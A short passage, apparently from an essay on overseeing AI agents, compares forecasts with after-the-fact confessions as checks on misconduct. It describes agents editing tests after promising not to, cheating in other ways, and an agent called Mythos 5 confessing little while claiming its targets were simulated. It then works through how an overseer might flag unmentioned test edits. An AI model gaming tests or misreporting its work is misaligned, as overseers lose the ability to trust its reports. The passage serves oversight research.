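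Unlike a forecast, a confession doesn't require the agent to predict how a long job will unfold, and it can cover misconduct that nobody thought to ask about. It is also easier to reward safely, because it comes too late to change what the agent did. Its main disadvantage is that it comes too late to prevent the harm. It also depends on the agent recognising its own mistake, and Mythos 5 might have confessed little because it kept insisting that its targets were simulated.

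An overseer can use both the forecast and the final report. In the earlier example, the overseer flagged 50 honest runs and 80 misbehaving ones because the agent had edited the tests after saying that it wouldn't. Suppose that honest agents mention nine out of ten such edits in their final reports and misbehaving agents mention half. The unmentioned edits would then come from 5 honest runs and 40 misbehaving ones, so 89% of those flags would be right. The overseer could review these runs first and those with admitted edits later. This check would still miss the other 20 misbehaving runs, in which the agent left the tests alone, as it had forecast, but cheated in some other way.
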